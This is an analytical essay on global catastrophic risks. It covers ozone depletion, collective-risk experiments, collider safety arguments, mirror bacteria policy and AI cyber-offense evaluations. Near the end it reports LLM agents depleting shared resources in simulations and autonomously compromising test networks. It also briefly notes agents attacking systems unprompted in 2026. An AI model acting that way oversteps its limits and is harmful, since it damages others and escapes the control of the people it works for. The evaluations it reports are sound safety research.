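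A collapse in farming or fishing could reach the threshold. With two-thirds of the ozone gone, crops and plankton would receive more ultraviolet radiation than they have in any large-scale test. On the simulated path, devastation seems unlikely before the middle of this century. It seems possible later, especially after tropical ozone collapses, but the simulations don't show that it would be extremely likely.

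The path is also improbable as a forecast. People would have to keep making more CFCs for about 80 years while the sun burned them faster every summer, yet some countries had already banned most CFC sprays before anyone saw the hole. In comments reprinted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Young said he hoped people would never have let things get that far. Newman's and Young's models are best read as estimates of what the chemicals could do, since neither includes governments or consumers who respond to the damage.

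CFCs were therefore probably not catastrophic by default. Governments controlled them through ordinary diplomacy. Without a treaty, national bans and public alarm would probably still have limited the damage, though later and less completely.

Crutzen thought the world had come much closer to disaster than this suggests. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (Crutzen, 1995), he considered what would have happened if the chemical industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine. He estimated that, atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone. He believed a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge to explain it or the instruments to measure it. Before 1974, nobody had considered what industrial chlorine or bromine might do to the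 stratosphere, so he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

This is an expert's judgement, not the result of a simulation. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, which gave firms a reason to avoid it, so luck may not be the whole explanation. But nobody avoided it to protect the ozone layer. The treaty depended on early warning. Scientists understood the danger about 11 years before the ozone hole became public knowledge, and even then the worst of the damage was still decades away. If the damage had come first, governments would have had to respond to something they couldn't explain, and the chemicals would have stayed in the air for decades after production stopped.

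Bostrom suggests a similar variation in which the chemistry is the same as in reality, but industry needs far more CFCs and their effect on the climate builds up unnoticed.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley also discovered, in 1921, that a lead compound stops car engines from knocking. Lead was already a well-known poison, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. Leaded petrol still spread across the world, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

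The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year and saves $2.45 trillion, or about 4 per cent of world output. At that rate, leaded petrol would take about a thousand years to kill 15 per cent of today's population. Lead shows that the Type-2b mechanism can do enormous damage for a century, even when people know about the danger, without approaching Bostrom's threshold.

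Phasing out leaded petrol also required less international cooperation than phasing out CFCs. Most of the lead from a car settles near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit, whatever its neighbours do. Countries still took decades to ban it, which suggests that the obstacle is often domestic as much as international.

### Games with a common loss

Experimenters can give small groups real money and test how often they cooperate under different risks. One treaty can't show this, because nobody can repeat the events of the 1980s with the risks changed.

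The standard design comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then saw what the others had paid. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. A player's fair share was €2 per round, which left them with €20.

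The table compares that €20 with what each player could expect to keep if nobody paid anything. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected to keep if nobody pays | Kept if everybody pays a fair share | Average fund | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | €73 | 0 of 10 |

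Only the first row shows a clear failure of cooperation. At a 90 per cent risk, every player would have been five times better off if the group had succeeded, yet half of the groups failed. The average fund was within €2 of the target. At 50 per cent, paying nothing and accepting the gamble is as good on average as meeting the target, and at 10 per cent, a group that cared only about money would do best to pay nothing.

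Most groups at the lower risks also gave up a good deal of money without reducing the danger at all. At 10 per cent, they contributed an average of €73, about €12 per player, and still missed the target. Some players may have contributed for other reasons, since the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate protection.

In Bostrom's example, no single person's choice makes a noticeable difference, so the failure of half the groups at a 90 per cent risk does not directly test it, though it might seem to support him. In a group of six, a player who pays €4 provides a thirtieth of the target in one round. Cooperation is probably easier in experiments of this size than it would be among billions of strangers.

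### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to pay, but the threshold for a real danger is rarely known so precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of crossing a known threshold made groups very likely to cooperate, even if the players didn't know how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

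*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by the same pair that shows how the incentives work. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each player, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

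Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*w*, so it is worth €15/*w* + €0.05 to the player who buys it. Buying one of the more expensive chips is in that player's own interest only if that value is more than €1, so *w* must be less than about 16.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
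|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups began to succeed where the calculation predicts. Each chip was worth at least €2 to the whole group, ten times its value to the buyer, so the group always gained by buying more. But when the range was wide, each player gained by leaving the buying to others.

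Scientists might be able to narrow the range by detecting early signs of a dangerous change. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this idea with 240 people in groups of six, using a version of Milinski's game. Each player had $40, and if the group missed the target, everybody lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Players could announce non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

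When the target was known to be $120, 90 per cent of the groups reached it. When the players knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30 per cent of the groups paid in $120, the average target. In two other conditions, a warning halfway through narrowed the range. The share of groups paying in $120 was 40 per cent when the new range was $84 to $156, and 70 per cent when it was $108 to $132. Each condition had only ten groups, so even the larger improvement could be due to chance.

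Considerable risk also remained when the warning was narrow. Groups could have made themselves completely safe by paying in $132, or $22 per member, just $2 more than each member's fair share of the average target, but only two of the ten groups did so.

Communication seems to help. Hurlstone's groups did better with a known target than Milinski's did at a 90 per cent risk, although the expected loss was the same. The pledges may be the reason, but the comparison is weak because there were only ten groups on each side. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, in which some players started with less money because the software had made them pay in the opening rounds. Without communication, the richer players went on paying much less than the poorer ones. When players could make pledges, the richer ones offered to compensate, the poorer ones believed them, and far more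 groups succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a test with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, in which even very limited communication got groups to act.

Hurlstone and colleagues report that, across several experiments with uncertain thresholds, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then paid less than they had pledged.

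### AI agents sharing a resource

In related experiments, people take from a common stock instead of paying into a common fund. Studies reviewed in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* found that uncertainty does harm here too, because people take too much when they don't know how much they can take before the stock collapses.

Researchers have begun to put AI agents in the same position. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish, shared by five agents running on the same language model. Whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to that limit, so together they could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tonnes, the fish died out. Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake or exhausted similar resources, and even the best kept them going for a full year in fewer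 than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other, and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

Reasoning at length before answering does not necessarily make models more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models 100 points to keep or put into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. OpenAI's GPT-4o shared its points 96 per cent of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason, did so 20 per cent of the time. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a repeated game where agents could pay to punish low contributors. Several ordinary models cooperated steadily, but the o1 models often did not.

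The reasoning models may simply have worked out that keeping the points always leaves an individual better off in Li and Shirado's version of the game. In a game with a known threshold, careful thought should instead lead an agent to contribute, as long as it expects the others to do so. The results therefore don't show that reasoning makes agents selfish in general.

Newer models have replaced all of those in these experiments, and small changes to the instructions can alter what an agent does, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the systems of 2026 behave. The conflict between individual gain and collective harm is more likely to last. Companies could each gain by handing a little more work to agents that serve only their own user, and together these choices could exhaust resources, congest services or, as some writers on AI fear, lead to a gradual loss of human influence.

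### Why the treaty did better than many laboratory groups

Nobody in 1987 knew how much chlorine the atmosphere could safely take. Judging by the threshold experiments, the negotiations should have failed. They probably succeeded because each tonne of CFCs that a country kept out of the air reduced skin cancer slightly, regardless of any threshold. For the United States, that benefit alone was worth far more than the cost. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, contributing a €1 chip returned only €0.50 to the whole group, apart from its effect on the threshold.

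Unlike the players, the negotiators could also change the rules. They added trade restrictions, payments to poorer countries and a date for the next review, and they could tighten the cuts as they learned more. A player who broke a pledge in the laboratory faced no penalty, except perhaps losing the trust of the other five players. The cost of cooperating on ozone also fell over time as industry developed substitutes, whereas the cost of a €2 contribution in the experiment stayed the same in every round.

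These differences make Montreal a poor guide to harder problems. Bostrom points out that efforts against global warming have gone much less well. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so the saving from using them is larger than it was for ozone-depleting chemicals. Millions of businesses and billions of households burn them, so regulating a few factories would not be enough. People also remember Montreal because it worked, so it is not a representative example of environmental treaties.

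The experiments have the opposite bias in some respects. Students playing for €40 over about an hour can't build institutions, and they risk none of their own money. But the experimenter tells them at the start that a disaster is possible and what causes it. The people who bought the first refrigerators with CFCs had no such warning, because chemists took more than 40 years to work out that the chemicals threatened the ozone layer.

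## Safety assessments made before the technology is used

Scientists could keep measuring the damage from CFCs as it grew. Some hazards would not allow this, because nobody would survive the first disaster to learn from it. Nobody can safely test whether an experiment will destroy the Earth, so the people in charge have to rely on theory and on evidence about whether similar events have already occurred in nature without harm.

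### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. He wondered whether it could make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, releasing enough energy for the reaction to spread. Bostrom recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this.

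Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation, and they found the losses were always larger. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers their case convincing. But the three physicists admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

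They gave no figure for the risk. But Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

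The figure is therefore probably worthless as an estimate. It is better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck's interview appeared in 1959, and as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected it.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the United States detonated a new type of hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it was 15 megatons. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

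The Castle Bravo explosion was almost twice as large as the top of the predicted range. That range reflected only uncertainty about the processes the designers had considered, so it couldn't account for one they had wrongly ruled out. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The Castle Bravo calculation was easier to get wrong, because the designers had to predict how much energy the bomb would release, and any sizeable omission would make that prediction wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so their conclusion would survive any error smaller than the difference. But an omission like Castle Bravo's, which left out more than half of the bomb's energy, could exceed even a fairly large margin.

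### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for such mistakes. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall chance is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

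Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the report's own calculation would hardly change the total.

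A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- The calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
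- The model. Castle Bravo's designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction that mattered.
- The theory. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat.

The formula's weak point is *P*(*X* | not *A*), which nobody can measure. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't usually mean the bridge will fall. If the reader in the example puts *P*(*X* | not *A*) at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total stays at about one in a billion. The formula therefore can't establish that an experiment is dangerous, but it shows when a very small risk estimate deserves little trust.

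*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case involving the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. If there is even a one in a million chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger.

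One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and some physicists would say that a disaster from black holes at the LHC is as implausible as one from dropping a pencil.

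They also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and reports should be taken at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

Colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started work at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. They worried about three possibilities:

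- A strangelet, a hypothetical clump of "strange" matter, might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the planet.
- A microscopic black hole might form and swallow the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay.

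The strangelet disaster would require a series of steps. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged clumps would have to hold together, and RHIC would have to make one. The clump would then have to survive slowing down and start absorbing nuclei. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three steps convincing.

Two groups of physicists, one led by Wit Busza for Brookhaven and one at CERN, reviewed the danger and looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of the collisions are at least as violent as RHIC's. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one should have destroyed the Moon by now.

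Busza's group calculated that, on one set of assumptions, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Kent noticed that this result rules out much less than it seems to. If the chance of catastrophe at RHIC is a small number *p*, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is 10,000*p*, and the chance that the Moon has survived is e^(−10,000*p*).

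| Chance of catastrophe at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survived |
|---|---|---|
| Close to certain | 10,000 or more | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is therefore consistent with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. By the usual 95 per cent standard, it rules out only chances above about three in 10,000. The reasoning is the same as for the years without a nuclear war.

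In its first paper, Busza's group had called an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the risk "a comfortable margin of error". The group dropped the phrase after Kent complained, and a refined calculation lowered its limits tenfold. The CERN group's main limit was two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, and it concluded that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe. If the true risk were at that limit, running RHIC for that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

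Kent emphasises that these figures are upper limits, not estimates, so the risk could be zero. Busza's group also considered the theoretical arguments sufficient by themselves. But the US government had allowed RHIC to go ahead partly because of the group's first paper, and Kent knew of no attempt to get approval again after the revision.

### How small a risk would be acceptable

Two in 100 million is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But multiplying it by the six billion people then alive gives 120 deaths on average. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The head of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rújula, called this multiplication "absurd".

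Kent then compared colliders with nuclear waste. Under British guidelines, operators were to keep reducing risk until the yearly chance of serious harm to the most exposed people, often only a handful, was below one in a million. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be around 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting everyone who might live over the next billion years would lower it to 10⁻²².

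Such limits may be impossible to meet. Kent's critics also pointed out that his comparison ignores the benefits of physics, and he partly agreed. Some preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. He wanted people to agree on a risk threshold before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted reviewers to have no stake in the result.

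### What only survivors can see

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the Earth's survival for over four billion years is less reassuring than people often assume, because nobody could ever observe that their own planet had been destroyed. Even if catastrophes wiped out most planets every 10,000 years, any remaining observers would be on the planets that survived, and they would see a long and peaceful past.

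One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. None of the other planets has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Astronomers would have noticed, because they could still detect its gravity. Many stars are more than ten billion years old, which is also reassuring. But this method doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would travel at the speed of light, so we would see it only as it destroyed us.

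Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used when the Earth formed. Suppose catastrophes strike each region of space at random, once every *τ* years on average. The chance that a region escapes for *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* were a billion years, 63 per cent of the remaining regions would disappear every billion years, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this date with a model of when habitable planets form, and calculated that *τ* is at least 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and at least 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence.

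The Brookhaven review had suggested that such disasters would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would cause them. A limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years therefore implies a yearly risk from colliders of no more than 10⁻¹². With six billion people, that is equivalent to about one death every 170 years. Tegmark and Bostrom called this "reassuringly small", although it is 1,000 times Kent's limit.

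The correction removes one possible flaw but introduces others, since it depends on the planet model and on reasoning about observers. Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC ran for five years before anyone corrected the original argument. The LHC's safe operation so far can't settle the matter either because, by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, nobody would be here to report a disaster if one had happened.

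### Several arguments in place of one

The 2008 LHC review of black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano handled this problem better, by using three arguments, each meant to apply if the earlier ones failed. They first argued that several physical theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If both arguments failed, a black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that cosmic rays would also have produced in dense stars, destroying stars that astronomers can still see.

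If each of the three arguments had a one in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail together only one time in a million. As with Fouchier's safeguards, this figure depends on the failures being independent. If there were a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, the chance of them all failing would be at least one in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues praised the review but thought it shouldn't settle the question. They assumed, for illustration, that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had given a good argument for a figure that low, but the LHC still went ahead.

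### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody can make one, but chemists have built some mirror-image enzymes, and other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts.

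Some scientists once wanted to make mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly because the bacteria might produce useful drugs. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the US National Science Foundation gave researchers $3 million in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". In December 2024, 38 scientists, including former supporters of the idea, warned in *Science* that nobody should create such organisms. Zimmer (2024) reports that they had spent weeks searching earlier research for evidence that their fears were wrong.

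In an article for Think Global Health, some of these scientists estimate that the ability to make mirror bacteria is 10 to 30 years away. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or clear a mirror infection. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and perhaps plants, and nobody could remove them from the environment.

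An accidental release of mirror bacteria could matter as much as an attack, because the bacteria would multiply however they were released. At first, an accident may even be more likely. Few people would want a weapon that harms indiscriminately, whereas many researchers might have had innocent reasons to make the bacteria, and ordinary pathogens sometimes escape from laboratories. Designers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the scientists warn that somebody else could later remove that safeguard.

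Natural evidence is much less helpful for assessing mirror bacteria than it was for colliders. Cosmic rays have caused collisions something like those in colliders countless times, but nobody knows of a mirror bacterium that ever lived on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude engineered microorganisms from their limit. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but they have to infer how a whole organism would behave.

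### The scientific dissent

The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that some researchers think it unwise to raise alarms and call for moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is possible or dangerous. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the warning's 300-page technical report.

There are also biological reasons for doubt. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* mentions that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. According to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers noted that the reversal that hides the bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

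The formula of Ord and colleagues also applies to arguments that a risk is high, where doubts about the argument lower the estimate. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the scientists' biological case is right. Suppose also that a release would have a 50 per cent chance of devastating civilisation if the case is right, and would be harmless if it is wrong. The risk from one release is then 5 per cent, which would still be a very strong reason not to make the organism, especially if it has little use.

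NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in mirror life. Individual mirror molecules, however, could make good drugs because they last longer in the body. They can't reproduce, and chemists can make them without a mirror cell. The dissenters therefore have a stronger case against broad limits on mirror chemistry than against a ban on making the organism.

### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the scientists behind the warning in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. Later that year, the scientists wrote that they knew of nobody who still had mirror life as a long-term goal.

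Deciding where permitted work should end is harder. Experts at a British meeting, summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can copy itself. A WHO FAQ (2026) reports that some scientists would stop earlier, at mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would need to make its proteins. In a March 2026 brief published by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers proposed a global forum to define such limits.

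The American government went further in July 2026, with a policy that prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, including, according to a footnote, the "creation of mirror organisms". The United States Government (2026) acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work, including privately funded research. The policy does not restrict most purely computational research.

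The White House released its policy on high-risk life science research on 28 July (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. The funding ban in a footnote to the White House policy had just made this slightly out of date, though a ban in one country is far from a complete policy.

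Scientists disagree about whether a ban on mirror-life research is premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The report quotes Lipsitch, the critic of the ferret experiments, as saying that the new American policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove too loose or too strict.

### Bad luck or competition

Colliders come closest to Bostrom's Type-0, in which even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. The physicists believed their machines were safe and weren't racing an enemy. Kent's proposals suit this kind of hazard because a year's delay for a better review would have sacrificed some knowledge but wouldn't have left anyone vulnerable to a rival.

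The first bomb test was closer to Type-2a, as in Bostrom's altered history of it. Compton was apparently prepared to accept some risk of ending life on Earth because there was a war to win. Germany, the rival that prompted the project, had surrendered two months before the test, but the war with Japan continued. Castle Bravo combined the two types. The United States built the bomb because it was competing with the Soviet Union, and the explosion was far larger than intended because the bomb's designers did not know how lithium-7 would behave.

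Mirror bacteria could have become a Type-0 disaster if researchers had made them before anybody understood the danger. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces the concern to a 1992 article in *Science*, yet funders supported such work decades later. Michael Kay, one of the scientists who changed their minds, told Salon (2025) that somebody would inevitably make mirror life unless people consciously chose to regulate it. That prediction is close to what "by default" means, except that ordinary scientific debate has already stopped the known projects.

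Now that the warning is public, a disaster would be more likely to come from somebody who disbelieved it or had a reason to ignore it. If 100 laboratories could one day make a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would be safe, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did so. The UN advisers, quoted in BBC Science Focus, expect further progress to lower the cost of making one and increase the number of people who might try. If making one became cheap enough for the apocalyptic residual, the danger would be Type-1.

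Mirror life could also become a Type-2a danger if governments came to suspect one another of developing it as a weapon. The research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing mirror life in July 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND advises the United States to work openly with China from the start, because an agreement limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

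## AI agents and cyber attack: tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026

Unlike mirror bacteria, AI agents that can break into computers already exist, so researchers can measure what they do. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and continue by itself for many steps. Such agents could make attack easier relative to defence, which would help anyone who wants to do harm. They can also attack someone without any person wanting them to, as several did in 2026.

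### What agents can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tracks progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even this faster trend.

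The estimates became less reliable as AISI ran out of hard tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But the February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5 months whichever model is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over.

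| Range | What the agent faces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended network, with access already gained | Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A second undefended network, with access already gained | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

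AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, says the newer model needed 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, presumably in its quickest run. AISI had expected to use the range for several months.

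The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and it lacked one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for computer security, thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He doesn't think the result shows that they could evade a good security team.

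In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

All of these tests measure attack against a fixed defence. In terms of a contest success function, they show what happens when the attacker's investment becomes more productive and the defender's doesn't, so they can't show who gains when both sides use the same models.

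Cyber capabilities spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Open models can also be very cheap. The Decoder reports that one long range test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

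### Three views of who gains

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that there is no single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. AI affects many parts of cyber conflict, from writing software to responding to intrusions, and it can help attackers in some and defenders in others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect attackers to have the advantage against critical infrastructure such as power and water because of "patch lag". Operators may not be able to interrupt a service to install a repair, or may depend on old software whose maker has gone out of business. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a tool finds it, while the operator benefits only if somebody can fix it.

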